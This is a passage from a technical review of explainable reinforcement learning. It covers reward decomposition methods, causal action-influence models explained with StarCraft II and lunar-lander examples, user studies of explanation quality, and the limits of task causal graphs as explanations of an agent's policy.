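On three Atari games, the method scored between 0.940 and 0.995 on a measure of how cleanly it divided the rewards, where 1 means that every reward belongs to only one component and 0 means that all components share it equally. But the components had no names and mostly corresponded to regions of the screen, and saying that an action brings "more reward from region 3" does little to explain why the agent chose it.

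Splitting the reward into components that can be collected separately may also be the wrong aim for some explanations. A lander that pursues the approach reward usually gets the landing reward too, so the method would tend to merge them. But Juozapaitis and colleagues had to keep the two separate to discover that their lander relied on shaping rewards. An engineer who wanted to use a learned split would have to retrain the agent with a rule like drQ's, because Grimm and Singh calculate each component's values under its own policy.

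### When the agent expects its reward

A Q-value also splits by time step:

Q(s, a) = R₀(s, a) + γR₁(s, a) + γ²R₂(s, a) + …

Here R_h(s, a) is the reward the agent expects h steps after taking action a in state s. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) train an agent to predict these terms separately. Their *temporal reward decomposition* lists the discounted rewards for the next N steps, followed by one number for all later rewards.

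In one example, a drone can fly down a path with four coins worth 1 point each or up a path with a treasure worth 4 points at the end. The discount factor is 0.95.

| Steps from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up (treasure) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both paths give 4 points before discounting, and the drone goes down only because the coins come sooner. Splitting the reward into coins and treasure would give differences of +3.52 and −3.26, which would wrongly suggest that the drone values coins more than treasure.

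The agent learns the list by comparing predictions made one step apart. A reward that is five steps away now will be four steps away after the next action, so the agent adjusts its entry for five steps ahead towards γ times the next state's entry for four steps ahead. It adjusts the entry for the current step towards the reward it receives. Correcting only the total did not work, presumably because many different lists have the same total.

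Towers and colleagues converted existing agents for three Atari games. The converted agents scored 399 in Breakout (up from 387), 1,444 in Space Invaders (up from 1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (up from 2,433). They also had extra training, so the decomposition may not have caused these gains, but it clearly didn't reduce the scores. It made training about 10% slower.

With a list of 40 steps, the Space Invaders agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps. The peaks in expected reward were sharp for the next few rewards and more spread out for later ones, as the agent became less sure of the timing. In the submarine game Seaquest, firing brought an early gain compared with doing nothing, then a matching loss, then no difference, apparently because an agent that didn't fire now would fire a moment later. A lander that coasts for one frame before braking would probably show the same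 pattern.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) extend decomposition from rewards to events in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*. Their method predicts the probability that an event will happen exactly h steps from now. They tested it on a simulated taxi that earns 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off, loses 1 for each move, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. Traffic makes one move in ten fail.

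Two states of this task differed only in the fuel level. With 10 units, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger after four or five steps and finish after nine or ten. With 9 units, it would probably refuel somewhere between steps 4 and 12, and not reach the passenger until about step 18. Comparing the two shows that the policy here switches from going straight to the passenger to refuelling first when the fuel drops from 10 units to 9.

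Event probabilities also show risks that an expected reward can hide. Suppose that at some step the taxi has a 90% chance of a drop-off and a 10% chance of running out of fuel. The expected reward is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 points, the same as for a 40% chance of a drop-off with no risk of running out of fuel. In one real case, the taxi chose a move with about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. The alternative was about as risky, but an engineer who saw that figure might well reconsider the penalty for running out.

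Ruggeri and colleagues compared the method's predictions with exact probabilities and found them accurate on average, with a mean squared error below 0.0006 for every event. But the largest single errors were about 0.28 for actions the taxi chose and 0.78 for actions it rejected, so an occasional contrastive explanation could be badly wrong, even though the researchers call the method reliable.

The taxi is also a small task. The explanation has to stop at some horizon H, and if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the part it omits can be as large as γ^H/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and H = 30, this is about 74, compared with a largest possible Q-value of 100. The omission hardly matters for a taxi that finishes within 30 steps, but a lander might be a hundred frames from the ground. Towers and colleagues handle long tasks by having each entry cover several steps, which makes the timing less precise.

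### Which features raised the expectation

If the crash component favours firing, an engineer may want to know whether this is because of the lander's speed, height or angle. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, look for the features behind each component. Their method learns one mask per component, which lets through part of the state and hides the rest. They set three criteria for what the masks let through:

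1. Sufficiency: the visible features are enough to predict the reward or choose the action.
2. Sparseness: each mask lets through as little information as possible.
3. Orthogonality: the masks for different components share as little information as possible.

Without sparseness, a mask that hid nothing would do perfectly well. Without orthogonality, every component could have the same mask.

The features must also stay the same when irrelevant parts of the state change. An ordinary saliency map for the Atari game Gopher highlighted the scoreboard, although the score changes as a result of a reward and can't be its cause. The researchers therefore trained the method with versions of the images that left out the score. This requires knowing beforehand what is irrelevant.

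Lu and colleagues tested the masks by checking how often the agent made the same decision from the masked state as from the full state. They also estimated how much of the state remained visible.

| Game | Criteria | Same decision | State visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | All three | 84.6% | 11% |
| Gopher | Sufficiency only | 79.9% | 49% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | All three | 65.8% | 44% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Sufficiency only | 88.2% | 93% |

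In Gopher, the extra criteria gave much smaller masks that matched the agent's decisions better. In Ms. Pac-Man, they made the match much worse and changed about a third of the decisions, probably because the rewards in this game depend on one another. An energy pill earns points and also makes the ghosts edible, so it matters to both components, but orthogonality discourages their masks from overlapping.

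The masks in the table show which features predict the reward, but the agent acted on the full state and may have used other features. In a second version, the agent's component values depend only on the features the masks let through, which makes the explanation more faithful by design. In a small monster-and-treasure task where the true causes were known, this version's masks were closer to the correct ones (an average error of 0.51, against 1.91 for the first version). But in Ms. Pac-Man, where an explanation would be more useful, its masks hid almost everything, and the agent scored 19.8, compared with 29.9 when it used sufficiency alone.

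### Which experience produced the preference

An agent's preferences come from its past episodes, and an engineer may want to know which ones. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, study a related question for agents with several objectives. A user gives such an agent a weight for each objective, such as 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for saving energy, and the agent adapts its behaviour. TREX estimates how different kinds of behaviour affect the balance:

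1. Run the trained agent for 25 episodes with fixed weights, taking a random action one time in 20.
2. Cut the episodes into overlapping pieces of 20 steps and sort similar pieces into clusters.
3. Train one new agent to imitate all the pieces, and several others that each miss one cluster.
4. Compare how well these imitators do on each objective.

With equal weights on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the imitator trained on everything scored 1,781 for speed and 2,129 for saving energy. Leaving out a cluster of short, slow hops raised speed by 34% and lowered energy saving by 15%, which makes sense. Leaving out a cluster of long, fast strides lowered speed by 29% and raised energy saving by 11%. However, leaving out another cluster that also contained long, fast strides raised speed by 24%, so what a cluster looks like evidently doesn't always predict its effect.

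Removing a cluster sometimes makes the imitator worse on both objectives without much changing the balance between them. TREX therefore scores each cluster by |w₁Δ₁ − w₂Δ₂|, where w₁ and w₂ are the user's weights and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the relative losses on the two objectives. For a four-legged robot rewarded for moving both east and north, leaving out a cluster of diagonal movement caused a loss of 14% on one objective and 13% on the other, but the cluster scored only 0.004 because the balance hardly changed.

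TREX does not trace a preference back to the experience that produced it, because its episodes come from the agent after training. It shows instead which of the agent's current habits an imitator needs in order to strike the same balance. The imitators can also differ considerably from the original. In one setting of a swimming task, the agent scored 51 for distance and its imitator 70, a gap nearly as large as the biggest change from removing a cluster (from 70 to 50). Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and add that the method takes a lot of computation because every cluster needs a new agent.

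### Finding design faults in agents with continuous actions

The drQ method compares a small set of actions, but a robot's action is often a set of continuous numbers, such as the torque at each joint. *Actor-critic* methods handle this with two networks. The actor chooses an action, and the critic estimates that action's Q-value and indicates how to adjust the actor. MacGlashan and colleagues give the critic a separate output for each reward component and sum these outputs before adjusting the actor.

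Their influence measure, which shows how much a component affects the agent's choice, has a simple form:

I_i = λ‖∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, ∇ is the slope as the action changes, and λ is a constant. Q minus Q₋ᵢ is the weighted component i, so that component's influence is how steeply it rises or falls around the current action. Two steep components with opposite slopes therefore both have high influence, even if they cancel out.

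In one run of a two-legged robot, forward progress had more influence than the falling penalty except at two moments. The first was when the robot was about to fall into a pit. The second was when it met an obstacle it couldn't pass and stood still rather than fall over. An engineer could take the second moment as a sign that the robot needed to explore more.

Adding a timer to the lander's observations produced the clearest measured gain. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the typical error in predicting the landing bonus fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation between predicted and actual reward rose from 0.521 to 0.996. The case for forcing crash predictions to stay negative is weaker, because the researchers demonstrated it with the agent's memory cut from a million past steps to 20,000, the setting where the predictions drifted above zero most. The researchers also say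 that the agent eventually learned both the landing and the walking task without any of their fixes, so the examples don't show how much time an engineer would save on a new problem.

Splitting the critic slowed training from 174 steps a second to 142, and adding a procedure for reconciling conflicting updates slowed it to 26. That procedure is sometimes needed. On a four-legged robot that rarely fell, the agent without it did much worse than one with an undivided critic, because it predicted the rare falls badly.

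MacGlashan and colleagues also warn against using the components to predict the effect of a new reward. An engineer can halve the weight on fuel and immediately recalculate the total, but the new total still describes the old policy. Retraining may change the agent's behaviour and, with it, all the component values.

### Robots that see

For robots with cameras, explaining each small movement may not help, because moving a gripper to the left could be the start of reaching for any of several objects. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) instead treat a whole grasp or landing as one action. The robot receives an image with depth information, and each pixel represents grasping or landing at that place. For each reward component, a neural network produces a map with one Q-value per pixel. The robot adds the maps together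 and picks the pixel with the highest total.

Lu and colleagues applied reward decomposition to a simulated robot arm that had to pick up cubes in a fixed colour order, from purple down to red, and leave bowls alone. The reward had one component for shape and one for colour. Over ten runs, the robot made the best possible choice 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.6% for ordinary Q-learning, so the decomposition did not reduce performance. The researchers also applied the method to a drone looking for flat, coloured landing spots, but didn't test whether the explanations helped people in either task.

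One of their examples compares a blue cube, which the robot chose, with a red one:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |
| Difference | +0.540 | −0.229 | +0.311 |

The robot chose the blue cube for its colour, even though its estimated shape reward was 0.229 lower than the red cube's. But both objects are cubes, so grasping either would earn the same shape reward. The difference may come from the robot's estimated chance of gripping each cube, or from an error in its estimates. A user who read the label "shape" literally would wrongly conclude that the robot rated the red object as a better cube.

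## Causal explanation: why an action was taken and another was not

Reward components show what an agent expects to gain from an action, but not how the action would produce that gain. If the lander's crash-or-landing value is 10 points higher for firing the engine, an engineer can tell that the agent expects a better landing, but not that firing helps by slowing the fall, or that it wouldn't help a craft that was already slow. A causal explanation adds this information, but it needs a model of which variables in the task affect which others.

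### Variables, equations and interventions

A *structural causal model* describes part of the world with variables and equations. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) divides the variables into *exogenous* variables U, whose values come from factors outside the model, and *endogenous* variables V, whose values come from the equations. The model also includes the range R of values that each variable can take and, for every endogenous variable X, a function F_X that calculates the value of X from the values of the other variables.

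Their example is a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could start. Whether the wood is dry and whether there is enough oxygen are exogenous. If both conditions hold, the equation for the fire is

Fire = 1 if Lightning = 1 or Match = 1, and Fire = 0 otherwise.

The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and never the reverse. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. If someone could prevent the lightning, the equation for fire would simplify to Fire = Match. Putting the fire out would not affect the lightning, because fire does not appear in the equation for lightning.

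Halpern and Pearl mostly assume that no variable influences itself through a loop. The equations then have exactly one solution for each setting of the exogenous variables, and a graph can represent the model, with an arrow from each variable to those whose equations contain it.

### What would have happened otherwise

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, add probabilities for the exogenous variables and distinguish between seeing, doing and imagining. Their example is a clinic with two treatments. A patient's age, rescaled, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The physician gives treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 or over and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover on treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and on treatment 1 if it is below a lower limit, say 0.2.

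| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries among patients who received it (seeing) | 0% | 25% |
| Recoveries if every patient received it (doing) | 40% | 20% |

Someone who looked only at the records would choose treatment 1, although treatment 0 is twice as good. Treatment 0 looks useless because the physician gives it only to patients who are too old to recover.

Imagining concerns a case whose outcome is already known. Suppose a patient received treatment 1 and did not recover, and we want to know whether treatment 0 would have worked. Given the outcome, the patient's age must be between 0.2 and 0.8. Treatment 0 would have cured patients below 0.4, so the chance that it would have worked is 0.2/0.6, or one third. The calculation uses what happened to narrow down the exogenous variables, replaces the equation for the treatment, and solves the model again. The answer is a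 *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Answering "Why did the lander fire rather than coast?" also requires a counterfactual, because the lander did not coast.

A counterfactual alone does not always identify a cause. Halpern and Pearl describe two fires moving towards a house. Fire A arrives first and burns the house down, but without it fire B would have done so soon afterwards. Fire A is still clearly the cause. Under their definition, the effect need only depend on the cause in some suitably altered circumstances, such as firefighters arriving between the two fires. Limits on the permitted alterations stop fire B from counting as a cause as well.

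The lander raises the same problem, because if it skipped this burn, it would brake on the next frame and land safely. This burn still caused the safe landing, since the lander would have crashed if it had made neither burn.

### An equation for every action

*Distal Explanations*, a follow-up to the main work in this section, uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Rain is exogenous, because nothing the robot does affects it. The robot's location, whether it has coffee and whether the user has coffee are endogenous. The user gets coffee only if the robot has some, is in the right place and delivers it. An ordinary structural causal model, however, uses the same equation for "user has coffee" whatever the robot does.

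Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, give each variable a separate equation for each action that influences it. Their *action influence model* adds the agent's set of actions to a structural causal model, and the function F_X.A calculates variable X when the agent takes action A. Separate equations, unlike a single equation that treats the action as one more variable, tie every arrow in the graph to an action, so a program can start from the action and follow the arrows to its consequences.

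The main example is an agent for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base and an army and try to destroy their opponent's. In the simplified version used here, the agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build a barracks, train an offensive unit, and attack. Nine variables describe the state: the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and allied units, the health and location of the allied units, the location of the enemy, and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

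The number of allied units depends on the numbers of supply depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains a unit. Its equation is therefore

allied units = F_units.train(depots, barracks).

When the agent builds a depot, the number of depots depends on the number of workers. The variables for destroyed units and destroyed buildings have no outgoing arrows, and Madumal and colleagues call such end points *reward variables*.

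*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes the same idea as a set of structural causal models, one for each action. Every variable then has an equation under every action, so the StarCraft agent would need 4 × 9 = 36 equations. The model by Madumal and colleagues needs equations only where an action influences a variable.

### Complete and minimally complete explanations

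To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the program finds the variable that the action changes directly, called the *head*, and follows the arrows until they end at reward variables. A *complete* explanation lists the head, every variable in between and the reward variables, with their current values. For the supply depot, the chain is

supply depots → allied units → destroyed units and destroyed buildings.

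A complete explanation could overwhelm people if the graph were large. A *minimally complete* explanation therefore keeps only the head of the causal chain, the rewards at its end, and the variables immediately before the rewards. Madumal and colleagues base this choice on work by the psychologists McClure and Hilton, who found that the goal is the most important thing to mention when explaining an action. An agent's goal is its reward, but a reward is only a number, so the explanation also includes the variables that directly produce it. The rewards and these variables give only a long-term motive, so the head is included to give the immediate reason for the action.

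In the StarCraft example, the minimally complete explanation is no shorter than the full one, because the chain for a supply depot has only one variable between the head and the rewards. It would be shorter if the agent had a fifth action, training a worker. The chain would then run from workers to supply depots to allied units to destroyed units and buildings. With the depots omitted, the minimally complete explanation would be that the agent trains workers to have more allied units. A StarCraft player could fill in the missing step, but a beginner might not see how workers produce soldiers.

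Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that the right selection depends on what the listener already knows, and that they chose a simple rule because they assume nothing about the listener. The minimal sufficient explanation for reward components is guaranteed to keep enough advantages to outweigh every disadvantage, but their rule has no similar guarantee. A minimally complete explanation keeps variables for their position in the chain, even if their influence in the present state is tiny.

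### Why not build barracks?

An explanation of why an agent took one action rather than another must cite a difference between the two cases. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, compares two accounts of what that difference should be. According to the philosopher David Lewis, it should be something in the history of the actual event that would not have been in the history of the alternative. For example, Lewis went to Melbourne in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash University had invited him, and that invitation would presumably not have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. Lipton's rule instead compares the actual event with the actual absence of the alternative, so it does not require an imagined history. Madumal and colleagues cite Lipton's rule by way of Miller, but their procedure seems closer to Lewis's, because it compares the current state with an imagined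 one in which the agent would have chosen the other action.

Suppose the StarCraft agent has just built a supply depot and a user asks, "Why not build barracks?" The program answers in five steps:

1. It records the actual state: 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks, 22 allied units, 10 destroyed units and 7 destroyed buildings.
2. It finds the causal chain for each action. One runs from supply depots to allied units to the rewards, and the other from barracks to allied units to the same rewards.
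3. It constructs the counterfactual state, the best conditions for building barracks according to the model. Variables that come before the action keep their current values, and the equations calculate those that come after it. In the example, this state has 3 supply depots and is otherwise identical to the actual one.
4. It keeps only what differs, which is 1 supply depot against 3.
5. It adds the reward variables for the action the agent took and puts everything into a sentence template.

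The user then reads, with the wording slightly tidied, that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

Only the comparison of 1 depot with 3 favours a depot over barracks in this calculation, and the template leaves both numbers out of the sentence. The goal that the sentence mentions cannot distinguish the actions, because barracks also lead to destroyed units and buildings. Step 4 removes the 22 allied units, because their number is the same in both states, so the sentence does not explain that depots help to destroy units and buildings through allied units. Users would at least have seen this link in the part of the graph shown next to the sentence.

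An example in Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), an earlier version of the paper, is more informative because it gives a reason against the action not taken as well as a reason for the one taken. The agent trains marines, a type of soldier, and the user again asks why it did not build barracks. The explanation is that there are already 2 barracks, the optimal number, so it is better to train marines and have more allied units.

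The definitions behind the published example are also hard to apply literally, so a programmer would have to follow the example instead. In the chains above, supply depots do not come after barracks, so simulating the effects of building barracks should leave the number of depots at 1. The 3 evidently comes from the equation for building depots. The formula for the final comparison requires the two sets of values to overlap, but the text and the example keep the values that differ.

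### Learned equations in a hand-drawn graph

The agent in this work is *model-free*: it learns which actions lead to high reward without learning how the game works. Its policy therefore cannot show what would have happened after a different action, so Madumal and colleagues have to learn the equations separately. A person first draws the graph, which fixes the direction of every arrow. During training, the program records the state, action, reward and next state at each step. It then fits the equations to random batches of these records by regression. A record of the agent building a supply depot updates only the equation for building supply depots.

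With linear regression, the equation for depots might come out as

depots = 0.2 × workers + 0.6.

The coefficients are invented, but with 12 workers they give the 3 depots of the example. Madumal and colleagues call such values optimal, but they are optimal only if the agent plays well, because the regression is fitted to this agent's past behaviour. If the agent usually built far too many depots, the equation would predict too many, and the explanation would present that number as the one the agent should have.

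Madumal and colleagues argue that the equations need only be good enough to explain individual decisions, which is much easier than modelling the whole game. They also argue that people can easily specify the direction of the arrows in the causal graph by hand and test it against data. That is plausible for nine variables with familiar names, but they list the need for a graph in advance as a weakness. Later methods, including those in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* and *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), learn the graph from data. *CausalXRL* adds that tying arrows to actions is impractical when an agent controls many units at once.

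### Predicting the agent's next action

To check the learned equations, Madumal and colleagues used them to predict what the agent would do next. They reasoned that a model which could not do this would be no use to a person either. The program calculates each equation's value for its variable, measures the gap between that value and the current one, and predicts the action with the largest gap. In the StarCraft state above, with invented values for the last two rows, the calculation might look like this:

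| Action | Variable | Value from the equation | Current value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a supply depot | Supply depots | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Build barracks | Barracks | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Train a unit | Allied units | 23 | 22 | 1 |
| Attack | Destroyed units | 10.5 | 10 | 0.5 |

The rule predicts that the agent will build a supply depot. It assumes that the agent follows the best policy and always takes the action that makes the biggest correction. Madumal and colleagues describe this assumption as an approximation. It suits a game in which a player builds towards certain numbers of depots and soldiers, but an agent may have good reason to make a small correction first. For example, a lander that is far from the pad may correct a slight tilt before it tips over.

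The size of a gap also depends on the units of measurement. If the equation for training gave 25 allied units instead of 23, the gap would be 3 and the prediction would switch to training a unit, although adding three units to 22 is proportionally a much smaller change than tripling the number of depots. The published procedure does not put the variables on a common scale.

Madumal and colleagues tested the rule on six tasks, using three kinds of regression to fit the equations. The scores are the percentage of actions predicted correctly over 100 episodes after training.

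| Task | Variables / actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 4 / 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 |
| MountainCar (driving out of a valley) | 3 / 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 |
| Taxi (carrying a passenger) | 4 / 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 |
| LunarLander | 8 / 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 |
| BipedalWalker (two-legged walking) | 14 / 4 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
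| StarCraft II | 9 / 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 |

The neural network brought little benefit over linear regression and took longer to train (3.33 seconds against 0.144 for StarCraft). Madumal and colleagues attribute the high score in StarCraft to the game's clear causal structure. They attribute the score of about 57% in BipedalWalker to its continuous actions, which the model cannot handle accurately because it needs a separate equation for each action.

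These scores would be more informative alongside the accuracy of always guessing the agent's most common action. An agent that attacks on nine steps out of ten is easy to predict without a causal model, and Madumal and colleagues do not report how often each agent took its most common action. In *LunarLander*, even the best equations gave wrong predictions more than a quarter of the time. An engineer should therefore be cautious about using the model to explain an engine burn, since it would often have predicted a different action.

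### What 120 people learned

Madumal and colleagues then tested whether the explanations helped people. They recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and divided them evenly between four conditions:

- no explanation, only video of the agent playing
- relevant-variable explanations, based on a template by Khan and colleagues, which state that an action is likely to increase some variable
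- causal explanations from the action influence model
- detailed causal explanations, which split each action into smaller ones, so that building barracks becomes selecting a worker, a type of building and a position

The participants were 19 to 59 years old and rated their StarCraft experience about 2 out of 5 on average. They first learned to recognise the agent's actions, and anyone who failed a check of this could not continue. They then watched five 15-second clips. After each clip, they could ask as many "why this action?" or "why not that one?" questions as they liked, and those who received causal explanations saw a sentence and the relevant part of the graph.

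The test used eight new 10-second clips. After each one, participants chose what the agent would do next from three descriptions, or answered "I don't know". Four clips showed behaviour that a chain from the earlier explanations would account for, but with different numbers. The other four showed new behaviour that participants could work out by combining chains. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned nothing, for a maximum of 16.

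| Explanation | Mean score | Difference from no explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 2.40 | 0.006 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 1.67 | 0.097 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.43 | 0.930 |
| None | 8.53 | | |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The causal explanations also did significantly better than the relevant-variable ones, by 1.97 points (p = 0.034). The detailed version was not significantly better than either baseline, or significantly worse than the simpler causal version (p = 0.735). The extra detail therefore brought no measurable benefit, but the study does not show that it did harm.

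The scoring makes the differences look smaller than they are. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8, almost as much as the average person without explanations, but people hardly ever gave that answer. When Madumal and colleagues gave it no points, the mean fell only to 8.47 without explanations and remained at 10.90 with causal explanations. People with causal explanations got about 5.4 of the eight predictions right and people without explanations got about 4.2, while random guessing among the three descriptions would get 2.7. The gain is about one more correct prediction in eight, but it is uncertain, because the interval around the 2.4-point difference runs from 0.5 to 4.3.

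Participants did slightly worse on the new behaviour than on the familiar kind. In the group with causal explanations, participants who asked more questions or had more StarCraft experience did not score higher. According to the 2019 version of the paper, participants could still see the earlier explanations during the test, so some of the gain may have come from looking up a similar case rather than from a better mental model of the agent.

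It is also unclear which part of the causal explanations helped. They mention the agent's goal, which the relevant-variable template does not, and they come with a graph that leads to the reward. A sentence that only named the goal might have helped as much. A comparison with reward bars would have been useful, because they show what the agent is trying to achieve without a causal chain.

### Satisfaction and trust

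After each of the five clips in which they could ask questions, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for causal explanations.

| Rating | Compared with relevant variables | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.87 (p = 0.012) | 0.71 (p = 0.061) |
| Sufficiently detailed | 1.01 (p = 0.002) | 0.75 (p = 0.039) |
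| Satisfying | 0.74 (p = 0.029) | 0.63 (p = 0.082) |
| Understanding | 0.40 (p = 0.316) | 0.33 (p = 0.497) |

Participants rated causal explanations significantly higher than relevant-variable explanations on every scale except understanding. Compared with video alone, causal explanations differed significantly only on sufficient detail. Relevant-variable explanations averaged lower than no explanation on all four scales, so a weak explanation may leave people less satisfied than none. Participants' sense of understanding barely differed between conditions but their predictions did differ, so a study that only asked people whether they understood would have missed the effect.

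Madumal and colleagues had also expected better understanding to increase trust in the agent. Participants rated how confident they were in it and how predictable, reliable and safe it was, and none of these ratings differed significantly between conditions. The researchers suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy StarCraft player. If the agent did play badly, people who understood it better should have trusted it less, so the lack of an increase in trust would not count against the explanations.

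### A second study, with weaker results

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports another test of causal explanations, with 90 people and three scenarios built in StarCraft II. One was the original battle. In another, the agent had to find and rescue a missing unit. In the third, the participant chose actions to help the agent build a series of structures. Every participant saw all three scenarios, one with no explanation, one with causal explanations and one with a new type of explanation.

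| Scenario | Correct with causal explanations | Correct with no explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 53% | 38% | 0.019 |
| Rescue | 71% | 62% | 0.130 |
| Collaboration | 50% | 46% | 0.518 |

The causal explanations had a significant effect only in the scenario that Madumal and colleagues had already used, and with a different statistical test that result fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). The averages were better with causal explanations in all three scenarios, so they may well have a small benefit in the other two, but 30 people for each combination are too few to establish it.

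The new type of explanation came from a study in which thirty people wrote 240 explanations of the StarCraft agent's behaviour. They often mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible, such as training soldiers once the barracks were built. Psychologists call this an *opportunity chain*, in which one event enables another, which then causes the outcome. For example, water from a storm enables ice to form, and somebody slips on the ice the next day.

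A *distal explanation* adds the later action. In one example, the agent trains a marine because it has fewer than the optimal 18 allied units and because training will enable it to attack. This explanation also states the target number, which the earlier template left out. In the collaboration scenario, people chose correctly 81% of the time with distal explanations and 50% with causal ones. The differences in the other two scenarios were not significant, presumably because knowing what the agent intends to do next is most useful to someone who has to prepare for it.

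The comparison does not isolate the effect of mentioning a later action, because the researchers also changed the source of the reasons. They replaced the structural equations with a decision tree trained to copy the agent's choices. They argued that the equations, which describe the game, can show why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. The tree predicted the agent's actions more accurately than the equations in all six of the earlier tasks. In Cartpole, it was correct 97% of the time, compared with 86% for the best equations.

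## Causes in the world and causes in the policy

A causal graph of a task can be correct in every detail and still give the wrong reason for an agent's choice. Suppose a lander fires its main engine, and a graph shows that firing slows the fall and that a slower fall leads to a safe landing. It is tempting to conclude that the lander fired because it was falling too fast. Written out, the argument is:

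1. Firing slows the fall.
2. A slower fall makes a safe landing more likely, and a safe landing earns reward.
3. The agent's choice depends on how fast it is falling.
4. Therefore, the agent fired because it was falling fast.

Steps 1 and 2 describe the simulator and would be true even if the agent chose its actions at random. Step 3 describes the policy, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. A model of how actions change the state contains no information about the policy.

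The agent's training partly justifies explaining the firing by its effect, because firing earned reward by slowing the fall, and that reward strengthened the habit of firing. But an engineer usually wants to know what triggered the firing in this state and what would have stopped it.

### Two landers with the same graph

Suppose the lander also has a warning lamp, which lights up whenever the craft falls faster than 2 metres per second. One lander has learned to fire when its speed reading is above 2, and another to fire when the lamp is on. The lamp always works during training.

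| Speed | Lamp | Lander that uses speed | Lander that uses the lamp | Happens in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | On | Fires | Fires | Yes |
| Slow | Off | Coasts | Coasts | Yes |
| Fast | Off | Fires | Coasts | No |
| Slow | On | Coasts | Fires | No |

The two landers make identical flights, so a method that learns from those flights will produce the same causal graph for both. This graph has an arrow from speed to the lamp but none from the lamp to the landing, so a causal chain from the action to the reward leaves the lamp out. Both landers therefore get the explanation that they fired to slow a fast fall, which is true of only one. The other reacts to the lamp and will hit the ground without braking if the bulb fails.

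Real agents can make the same mistake. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that is trained in sunny California and might learn to treat a blue sky as a sign of safety.

### Is good prediction enough?

A defender of causal graphs could reply that a graph that predicts the agent's actions must have some connection to the policy. For instance, the high accuracy of Madumal and colleagues' equations in StarCraft would be a strange coincidence if the policy did not depend on the variables in them.

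The two landers show the limits of this reply. The rule "it fires above 2 metres per second" predicts both of them perfectly, so its success can't be evidence for one account over the other. Testing the rule on new flights doesn't help if the lamp works on those flights too. If the lamp fails on 20 steps out of 1,000, the rule still predicts the lamp-using lander correctly 98% of the time, but it is wrong on all 20 steps where the two accounts predict different behaviour.

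Poor predictions count against an explanation, but accurate ones support it only if the test includes states in which the possible causes would lead to different actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) raises a similar problem for explanations of whole policies. It argues that methods that build such explanations from a limited set of episodes typically lack a formal way to measure how well the explanations reflect the agent's decisions or apply to new situations.

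### Copying the policy

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* tries to close the gap by combining a causal graph with a decision tree that imitates the policy. To keep the tree readable, the researchers limit it to as many leaves as the agent has actions. The limit does little harm to accuracy, and in StarCraft the small tree predicted the agent's actions better than an unlimited one (97% against 86%). In *LunarLander*, however, the small tree was right 72.8% of the time, hardly better than the equations it replaced.

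To explain an action, the program lists the variables the tree checked to reach it and keeps only those that also lie on the action's causal chain. In one example, the tree selected a supply depot because there were 4 allied units and 1 barracks. Barracks are not on the chain from depots to victory, so the program cites only the allied units. To answer a question about a different action, the program moves a value just past the point where the tree branches, in one case to 1.99 barracks, and compares the result with the actual state.

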